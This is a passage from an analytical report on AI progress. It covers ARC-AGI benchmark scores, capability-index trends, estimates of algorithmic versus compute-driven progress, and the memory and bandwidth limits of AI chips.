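ARC Prize concluded that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to these scores. That is probably true of GPT-4 answering in one go, but several things had changed at once, because o3 had much more reinforcement learning, used far more compute per puzzle, and had been trained on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version that wasn't trained on those puzzles. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version, and scored 53% at its medium setting. Other reasoning models scored between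 5% and 76%, such as o1-pro at 23% and o3-mini at 35%, so the jump also depended on how much training and compute each model had.

### The successor tests

ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Many of them combine several rules, and people needed 2.7 minutes on average.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | April 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% |
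| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% |

Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise, so models went from no measurable ability to 90% in little more than a year. Part of this gain probably came from training on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of them, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colours in its working, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the test. It also reports that the latest language models without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

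The third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score for each completed level is the ratio of a person's actions to the model's, squared and capped at 100%. A model that finished every level with twice as many actions as a person would score 25%. The scores below come from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* and *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

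| Model | Released in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

At 5× a year, training compute roughly doubles in the five months between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so compute alone probably doesn't explain a rise from under 1% to 63%. The squared score makes the rise steeper, and the software around the model also matters a lot. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% instead of 7.8% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model then solved all six levels of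 one game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with similar provider-specific software, according to an October 2026 report by EconoTimes.

Developers may also have prepared for the test once its format was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on the test, and only tied with two other models. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way.

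### A steeper trend in the capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends less on any one test. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The first line rises by 6 points a year. The second starts almost 5 points above it in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year.

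Pairs of related models show a jump of about the same size. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, 25 days later. V3 has an ECI of 133.1 and R1 of 139.7. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 model, and the one trained to reason at length scored 5.7 points higher. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, but a gain of this size equals about a year of progress on the older trend. The added training also took little compute. Khatri and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining.

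The change of slope is harder to attribute to reasoning. GPT-4 had an ECI of 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the record was only 126.5, held by Claude 3 Opus. In the following year, models without reasoning gained 11 points. The average of 6 points a year combines a nearly flat year with one almost as fast as the reasoning era. GPT-4's score could be too high, since its 90% interval runs from 121 to 130 and the next version scored four points lower. But even if its true score was 122, progress was more than twice as fast in the second year, before reasoning models held all the records.

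Epoch AI found similar timing in an earlier analysis. It looked for a single break in the trend and found one in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. It put the pace at about 8 points a year before the break and 15 afterwards, using scores from as early as December 2021, which it considers very uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures. It fitted each curve to the early data and tested how well it predicted the following six months. Progress had accelerated on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. For these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. The line for reasoning models began with a jump and was two to three times as steep, though several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration.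 It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect most changes.

The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The faster trend may therefore apply mainly to subjects that suit reinforcement learning. In other subjects, someone must first build a way to mark answers, and *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that companies will start where doing so is likely to be profitable. A lack of problems with checkable answers could limit progress, much as the lack of labelled pictures limited image recognition before 2009.

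Extending the older trend from February 2025 would have given an ECI of about 144 in June 2026. The record by then was 162.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the forecast value in March 2025, 14 months early.

### Slower growth in new chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. Growth thus fell from 0.78 to 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, while the ECI's slope more than doubled. The ECI rose 8 points for each tenfold rise in chip sales before the change and 35 points after it. The simplest form of the claim, that capability grows in constant proportion to the current growth of chip sales, is therefore wrong for these years.

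The evidence is still consistent with a weaker link between chips and progress. Each quarter's sales add to the chips already in use, so growth in total computing power slows later than growth in sales. If sales growth drops from 6× to 2.5× a year and nobody retires old chips, the total still grows about 3.5- to 4-fold in the first year and almost threefold in the second. Companies also need time to install the chips, run experiments and train a model, which adds to the delay.

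More importantly, companies changed how they used their chips. Starting from DeepSeek's 3.75% of pretraining compute, a developer could increase reinforcement learning about 27-fold before it matched pretraining, while less than doubling total training compute. One tenfold increase uses up most of that room, and once the two are about equal, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than total compute for long.

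The first reasoning models show roughly how much a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raises ECI. OpenAI's o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 used more than ten times the reinforcement-learning compute and scored 4.4 points higher. Khatri and colleagues report a similar increase in compute from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4, whose scores differ by 7.8 points. If reinforcement learning had been the only source of progress, gains of 14 points a year would have required multiplying its compute by between 60 and 1,500 every year. No company could have kept that up for the nearly two years of Epoch AI's trend. Better methods, letting models work longer and, in 2026, better pretraining must have supplied much of the rest.

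### Rising cost per gain

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the returns to compute are very poor. OpenAI announced o1 with a chart on which its score in competition mathematics rose in a nearly straight line with compute, both in training and in use. Ord pointed out that the compute axis was logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the compute. Computer scientists usually take it as a sign of brute force when steady gains require exponentially more compute. Ord added that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach any given level of performance, but the next gain still requires the same multiple of compute as before.

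The o3 preview fits his description. About 172 times the compute raised its score by 11.8 points, or 5 points for each tenfold increase. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as a model thinks for longer, which is worse than a constant gain for each tenfold increase. The problem is also more serious for inference than for training, because a company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for longer thinking on every question.

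One reply is that the price of a fixed level of ability falls quickly. A year after o3 scored 87.5% at $4,560 a puzzle, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64, about 390 times cheaper. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.5-fold in a typical year, so nearly all of the drop came from better models and fewer attempts. But the size of the drop depends heavily on the score chosen. The o3 preview had reached 75.7% at $26 a puzzle, and the far higher price added only the last 12 points. If developers trained their models on similar puzzles, they also moved some of the cost from inference to training, and the price would fall less for unfamiliar tasks.

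Epoch AI's table of ECI scores allows a broader test of how long the extra cost of inference lasts. For a given level of ability, it seems to have lasted between six months and a year. Alibaba's Qwen3 model without long reasoning scored 139.0 in July 2025, about the same as DeepSeek-R1 had scored with long reasoning six months earlier. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its series, scored 146.3 in March 2026, within the margin of error of the 147.1 that o3 scored in April 2025.

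The cost returns with each new record. Five of the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records were OpenAI's "pro" versions, which use more compute per answer. They scored 0.3 to 3 points higher than the ordinary versions, equal to at most 11 weeks of progress at the current rate. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI's ordinary versions gained about 12 points a year, while a series ending with GPT-5.5 Pro gained 14, so the pro versions' extra inference accounts for an estimated 2 of the 14 points. The ordinary versions may also have come to use more tokens per question, but the ECI table doesn't list their costs.

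## How much of the progress comes from better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. The name is slightly misleading because it covers better training data as well as better methods. If algorithmic progress supplies most of the gains, a forecast based on chips alone leaves out most of them.

### Effective compute

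Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and finding how much less training compute is needed to reach it each year. Suppose reaching a certain loss took 9 × 10²² FLOP with 2021 methods, 3 × 10²² with 2022 methods and 10²² with 2023 methods. The compute needed then fell by a factor of 3 each year. A training run that uses 10²³ FLOP in 2023 would produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10²³ FLOP in 2021. This larger number is the run's effective compute, with 2021 as the base year.

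If compute grows 5× a year and the compute needed for a given level of performance falls 3× a year, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15× a year. Performance tends to rise by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so each share is calculated with logarithms. Compute accounts for log 5 / log 15, or about 59% of the growth, and better methods and data account for the other 41%. If the compute needed fell 10× a year instead, compute's share would drop to 41%.

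Epoch AI's review of the research describes two ways to estimate how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score falls each year. The simpler way is to fit a line through the training compute of models with about the same score, released at different times. Few models have both a known training compute and a comparable score, so these lines can be implausibly steep. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the improvement would be 5¹², or about 244 million times. The other way is to fit one formula to many models at once. This uses more of the data, but the researcher has to assume how compute, time and performance are related.

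### Estimates from 3× to 20× a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023, measured on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of mostly newspaper text. In this version, a parameter or a token counts for more each year, at a constant rate. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3), a gain of close to 3× a year. From 2014 to 2023 that compounds to about 22,000×, while the compute developers used grew roughly a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied 58% of the combined growth.

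A second calculation in the same paper attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute, with a larger share in later years. Better methods accounted for 41% of the gain from a 2012 neural network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 11% of the gain from that LSTM to GPT-3. (An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time and was the standard design before the Transformer.) The methods' share probably fell because compute budgets grew much faster after 2018, while methods improved at about the same rate as before.

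The 22,000× figure is an extrapolation, and no two models in the data differ by even 10,000×. The formula also assumes that all laboratories are equally skilled at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that this could badly bias the result in either direction, and Epoch AI concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, Epoch AI puts the 95% interval at 1.5× to 64× a year.

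Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a score fitted to 1,324 benchmark results from 179 models, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability is

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

where k is the gain from compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three series of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in each series share a training recipe and differ in size. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

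If compute grew 5× a year, it would have added 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 a year. Adding the 0.30 from better methods gives 0.57, close to the frontier's actual rise of 0.55 a year. By this estimate, compute and methods each contributed about half of the progress. But k comes from only twelve models, and the formula attributes more of the observed progress to methods when a model series seems to gain less from compute. LLaMA 2 alone has a k of 0.20, which gives an estimate for methods of 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives about 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×.

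Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, estimated how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of AI ability falls, which he calls catch-up progress. He got a median of 16× a year and settled on a best guess of 20×. Followers have advantages that leaders lack, mainly distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. But distillation requires the larger model to exist already, and the count leaves out the compute used to train it. Catch-up progress is therefore probably faster than progress at the frontier. Distillation can't be the whole reason for the high estimates, though, since Ho, Denain and colleagues left out distilled models and still got 6×.

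| Estimate | Performance measure | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Compute's share if compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 59% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 1× to 50× | 47% |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including reasoning | 10× | 2× to 50× | 41% |
| Scher's best guess | Catching up with earlier models | 20× | 2× to 200× | 35% |

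Estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Loss on ordinary text leaves out the gains from reasoning training, which Epoch AI estimates are equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute on some benchmarks. Benchmark scores include those gains, but they also rise when developers train for the benchmarks. The rest of the disagreement comes from uncertainty. Epoch AI's 80% range of 2× to 50× is consistent with compute supplying between 29% and 70% of the growth, so claims that either compute or better algorithms dominates are poorly supported.

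### How much comes from data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If algorithms became 10× as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. But both models are Transformers, and Epoch AI finds their designs too similar to explain a gain that large. It suspects that most of the gain came from better data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best text of 2025 improved results as much as 12 times the compute would have, and the best recipe as much as 3.7 times. The older text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the newer text came from a far larger crawl of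 the web, filtered by a program trained to recognise useful pages.

Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding them explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the gap between 15-fold and 44-fold suggests that the gains overlap when measured in compute. Forecasts that multiply the benefits of separate inventions are probably too high for the same reason.

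At 1.57× a year, compute would account for 78% of the growth, well above any figure in the table. The experiment leaves out reasoning training, synthetic data and better tokenisers, so the true rate is surely higher. The split between data and recipes may also change with model size. Data quality matters more to a small model, which has little capacity to waste on poor text, than to a large one, which can absorb almost anything. Patel and Han argue that many changes to the recipe were meant to make large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't measure that benefit.

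### Methods whose benefit grows with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit of the most important algorithmic improvements depends on how much computing power a developer has. The estimates above assume that a better method gives the same proportional gain to a developer with one graphics card as to one with a data centre.

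Researchers removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2, and different schedules for lowering the learning rate made almost no difference. All the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, gave a 7.9× reduction, although the separate gains multiplied to 21.7×. Adding generous allowances from other studies for better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only a few parts of a large model, raised the total to about 76×, still far below the estimated 22,000×.

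Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. The Transformers' loss fell faster as compute increased, so their advantage grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. They extrapolated an advantage of about 77 times at the compute typical of 2017. In contrast, replacing a Transformer's newer components with older ones barely changed how fast its loss fell with compute, so the newer components gave about the same advantage at every size tested.

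The other method that depends on scale is the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. Kaplan's older rule is nearly as good for small models but falls further behind as models grow. The gains below are extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
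| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else tested, plus mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

This works out at 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023 and leaves a gap of 6.5× to the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Better data could account for much of that gap.

The 2023 figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, since the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. A small error in either slope would therefore change it greatly. Epoch AI's review quotes a gain of more than 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP from the same project. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two scale-dependent changes still supply most of the gain if the difference in slope is 25% larger or smaller. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent years tuning Transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper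 curve. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, since a separate study of speech models had also found steeper curves for Transformers.

If the result is right, part of what researchers count as algorithmic progress appeared only because compute grew. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the tested changes and mixture-of-experts would have given a gain of only 16×. The remaining factor of 210, about two-thirds of the total on a log scale, came from using the same inventions on larger runs. In the worked example, this would raise the share of growth that depended on compute from 59% to roughly 86%. The inventions may still have mattered as much as they seemed to, because most of the progress needed both them and the extra compute, which would have gained much less without the Transformer.

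The difference affects forecasts when compute growth slows. Suppose budgets stop growing and compute rises only with chip performance per dollar, at 1.49× a year. If methods keep improving 3× a year regardless, effective compute grows 4.5× a year, or 55% of the earlier pace on a log scale. If two-thirds of the improvement in methods depends on growing compute, effective compute grows only about 2.6× a year, or 35% of the earlier pace.

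### The choice of baseline

Whether the more pessimistic of these two forecasts applies depends on how the 3× was measured. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without inventing anything new. The developer's methods seem to improve 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage widens as the models grow. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the methods stay twice as efficient from year to year, so they show no improvement. Both figures are correct, but only the second indicates whether researchers are still finding better methods.

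If estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from growing compute, they make a software intelligence explosion look more likely than it is. In that scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) argues that AI companies probably avoid most of this problem because they compare new methods with ones that are only a few months old, so compute has little time to grow between the two.

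In his made-up example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company should test the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5 times. On a log scale, growth in compute explains about a quarter of the apparent gain, and it would explain less over a shorter interval.

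The argument is sound for measurements made in this way, but it doesn't apply to the published estimates, most of which span years. Davidson is also guessing how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the second calculation. Frequent comparison also matters for hardware forecasts, because once the Transformer becomes the baseline, the benefit of its steeper curve is counted as part of the gain from compute. A company that stopped adding compute would still lose that benefit.

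Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers scale dependence only weak evidence against extrapolating past progress in methods. An observation by Epoch AI supports this caution. Capabilities improved a good deal over a year in which training compute hardly grew. Scale-dependent methods cannot explain this improvement, which more likely came from better data.

### Chips and researchers since the 1970s

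Another approach compares the output of the whole field with its resources. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that AI papers and patents had doubled about every ten years, while computing resources doubled about every two. They explain the ratio with a formula that economists use for factories:

output = A × computing^0.2 × researchers^0.8

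The exponents come from US accounts for the research and development industry, where pay makes up about 80% of the value produced, leaving an exponent of 0.2 for computing. If computing doubles every two years and nothing else changes, output doubles every 2/0.2 = 10 years. Growth in the number of researchers, which this calculation leaves out, should make output double sooner.

Performance on benchmarks grew much faster than the number of papers, doubling every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that their computing series, which covers all US computer equipment, does not capture a shift towards AI. Nvidia's revenue rose from 1% of US investment in such equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022. If performance is proportional to computing raised to the power 0.2, computing must double every six months for performance to double every two and a half years. The compute used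 in leading training runs did grow at about that rate from 2010 to 2022. This match is less impressive than it sounds, because the doubling time for performance depends on the scale used to measure it. For example, Douglas and Verstyuk divide chess ratings by 400 before treating them as logarithms, and a different divisor would have given a different doubling time.

Douglas and Verstyuk also report that the AI winters do not stand out from the long-run trend. But they have only one figure per decade before 2000, so a slump of six or seven years could easily fall between two figures and not show up. Their finding is therefore not a problem for Moravec's history.

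The formula gives researchers far more weight than computing power. Ten times as many researchers would multiply output by 6.3, while ten times as much computing power would multiply it by only 1.6. These weights describe research laboratories in general, where salaries are the main cost, but for an AI company that spends most of its budget on chips, the same method would give computing power the larger weight.

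### Experiments need compute too

The formula includes computing power as an input to research, whereas the usual estimates of algorithmic progress count only the compute used in the final training run. If researchers need large experiments to find better methods, compute contributes both to training models and to improving algorithms, so a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress too.

Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company can discover this only by running them at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that small tests can also undervalue a method, because its benefit may grow with size, and that some valuable methods might even make small models worse. Epoch AI gives reasoning training as a likely example, since it would have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2.

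A shortage of compute has also limited research on algorithmic progress. Gundlach's group ran only small experiments because it had little compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* tested only methods that the available compute allowed, which excluded a full mixture-of-experts model.

Some improvements take much less compute to find. Patel and Han showed a 12-fold gain from better text with runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP each, which a GeForce RTX 5090 could complete in about 26 hours at its peak speed. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested to them that automated researchers could look for such gains by trial and error. Each trial needs little compute, although somebody still has to check that the gain holds in a large model.

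METR found that additional computing power was not the main cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which also suggests that chips are not always the limit. But Anthropic already had a very large stock of chips, and AI assistants may have helped it use them better. The finding doesn't show what would happen to a company whose supply of chips stopped growing.

Historically, the number of researchers and their compute have usually risen together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that new experiments are the best way to make progress, because experts disagree sharply about how much a huge number of AI researchers would achieve. The most direct experiment would give similar teams different amounts of compute and compare the methods they found.

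DeepSeek is the closest real-world example of such a test. It had fewer advanced chips than its American rivals, and Epoch AI credits it with methods that achieved frontier performance with less compute than frontier models used. The shortage of chips evidently didn't stop its researchers from finding better algorithms, and may have pushed them to look for efficient ones. But DeepSeek was also catching up, and could learn from larger companies that had already run the experiments that failed.

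## Memory capacity and memory bandwidth

A chip shortage can be a shortage of memory as well as computing power. Moravec believed that computers' memory and speed had always grown together.

### One second to run through memory

Moravec observed that the first electronic computers had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations a second. Medium-sized computers of 1980 had a million bytes and did a million calculations a second, and for the largest supercomputers of 1998 both figures were a trillion. At this ratio of one megabyte per MIPS, a computer takes about a second to go through its memory once. The PDP-10, with 0.56 megabytes and 0.66 MIPS, took 0.85 seconds.

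Hans Moravec thought customers kept the ratio of memory to speed constant by asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or on memory. The first Macintosh models all ran at half a million instructions per second. The original, with an eighth of a megabyte of memory, seemed fast but could run only small programs, while the four-megabyte version was intolerably slow.

AI chips have far less memory for their speed. The table divides memory in bytes by peak operations per second.

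| Machine | Memory | Operations per second | Memory divided by speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macintosh, 1984 | 0.125 MB | 5 × 10⁵ | 0.25 seconds |
| Largest supercomputers, 1998 | 1 TB | 10¹² | 1 second |
| Nvidia H100, 2022 | 80 GB | 10¹⁵ (16-bit) | 80 microseconds |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips | 13.4 TB | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ (4-bit) | 19 microseconds |
| Moravec's estimate for the brain | 100 TB | 10¹⁴ | 1 second |

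A 16-bit multiplication differs from one of Moravec's instructions, but different units can't explain a gap of more than ten thousand times. The ratios for the H100 and the newer rack differ mostly because of units. If halving the bits in each number doubles the speed, the rack's ratio at 16 bits would be about 74 microseconds, close to the H100's.

Moravec knew of exceptions to his rule, such as audio and video processors, which have many MIPS for each megabyte. Training a neural network also takes a lot of computation relative to memory, because the chip can use each parameter for thousands of tokens after reading it once.

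Hardware passed Moravec's speed estimate for the brain years ago, but even the rack falls short of his memory estimate. The H100 has ten times the speed and 1/1,250 of the memory, while the rack has 7,200 times the speed and about an eighth of the memory. These comparisons don't measure how much memory a capable model requires. Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which is 1/200 of Moravec's memory estimate.

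Figures for one chip can also mislead, because linked chips can share a single copy of a model. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, and storing Kimi K2.6 leaves 140 gigabytes free, or 17.5 per chip. The GB200 rack has 179 gigabytes free per chip after storing the same model. Memory per chip grew 2.3-fold between the two machines, while free memory per chip grew tenfold. But data move much more slowly between chips than within them, so a data centre's memory doesn't work as one large store.

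### What fills the memory

Training takes much more memory than storing the parameters alone. In a common set-up, each parameter takes two bytes and its latest correction takes two more. The optimizer, which updates the parameters, uses another twelve bytes per parameter to store a more precise copy and two running averages. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model of Chinchilla's size needs 1.1 terabytes, or the memory of 14 H100s, before counting the intermediate results of each training step. Once everything fits, arithmetic speed usually limits training, because the chip processes a large batch of tokens each time it reads the parameters.

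Running a model has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. For each token, it stores numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. This key-value cache saves the model from processing the earlier text again, but it grows with every token. In the second stage, called decoding, the model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads all the active parameters and the whole cache but does little arithmetic on each byte.

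In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami, Yao and colleagues measured this effect by running two kinds of Transformer on an Intel processor. BERT-Base processes a text all at once, whereas GPT-2 generates text one token at a time. The models are almost the same size and do about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer because it had to read far more data from memory. The test used one text at a time, which is the worst case for GPT-2.

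### A limit on tokens per second

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6 on the GB200 rack, which can read 576 terabytes a second. Kimi is a sparse model, so each token uses only some of its parameters. But the tokens of many users between them use nearly all 500 gigabytes, which take 0.87 milliseconds to read. The cache for an 8,000-token prompt is about 280 megabytes and adds 0.0005 milliseconds for each user. The time for one decoding step with B users is therefore

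(500 GB + B × 0.28 GB) / 576,000 GB per second.

The table extends the calculation to prompts 16 times as long.

| Users served together | Stored text per user | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,000 tokens | 0.92 ms | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 8,000 tokens | 1.29 ms | 775 | 674,000 |
| 100 | 128,000 tokens | 1.65 ms | 608 | 61,000 |
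| 870 | 128,000 tokens | 7.63 ms | 131 | 114,000 |

Serving 8.7 times as many users at once raises total output more than sixfold when prompts are short but less than twofold when they are long, because users share the model's parameters but each has their own cache. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Epoch AI puts the useful limit at about 870 users. Beyond that, computation, mostly for reading prompts, becomes the bottleneck.

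These speeds are upper limits. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that chips achieved only about 30% of their peak bandwidth and that each step had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. With those corrections, the speed in the second row would fall from 775 to about 107 tokens a second per user.

The rack could hold about 2,900 caches of 128,000 tokens. Reading all of its memory at each step would take 23 milliseconds at peak bandwidth and about 80 in practice, so each user would get about 12 tokens a second. Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35. Bandwidth is therefore a tighter limit than capacity when people are waiting for an answer. Capacity matters more for agents, which may leave a large cache in memory while they wait for a program to finish.

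### Growth of arithmetic, capacity and bandwidth

In 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee named the growing gap between processor and memory speeds the "memory wall". Gholami and colleagues found that over twenty years the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold, while memory bandwidth rose 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips rose 30-fold. The memory of a single GPU doubled every two years. According to ALLPCB, an electronics site, an Epoch AI survey of machine-learning chips from 2010 to 2023 found slower growth in all three quantities.

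From Nvidia's A100 of 2020 to its Rubin of 2026, low-precision arithmetic speed rose at least 56-fold and memory bandwidth 11-fold, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, published by an investment firm. Memory capacity grew least, from 80 gigabytes on the A100 to 288 on the Rubin. The Rubin figure comes from Sharma's *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* (2026).

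| Growth per year | Arithmetic | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server hardware over 20 years (Gholami and colleagues) | 1.7× | 1.4× (GPUs) | 1.3× |
| Machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 (ALLPCB) | 1.35× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| One chip, A100 to Rubin (Wing, Sharma) | at least 2× | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| All AI chips together (Epoch AI) | 3.4× | not given | 4.1× |

The imbalance is smaller than it appears in the third row, because part of the gain in arithmetic speed came from using numbers with fewer bits, which also take less time to read from memory.

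In the last row, bandwidth grew faster than arithmetic, the reverse of the trend for single chips. Epoch AI calculates total bandwidth by multiplying the number of chips shipped by the bandwidth of each, and gives a 90% interval of 4.0× to 4.5× a year for its growth. Most of this growth came from buying more chips, which adds both memory and arithmetic. Buyers also moved to chips with more memory, such as the H200, which has 76% more memory than the H100 but is otherwise similar. The two totals may cover slightly different chips and periods, so the gap between 3.4× and 4.1× is less certain than either figure.

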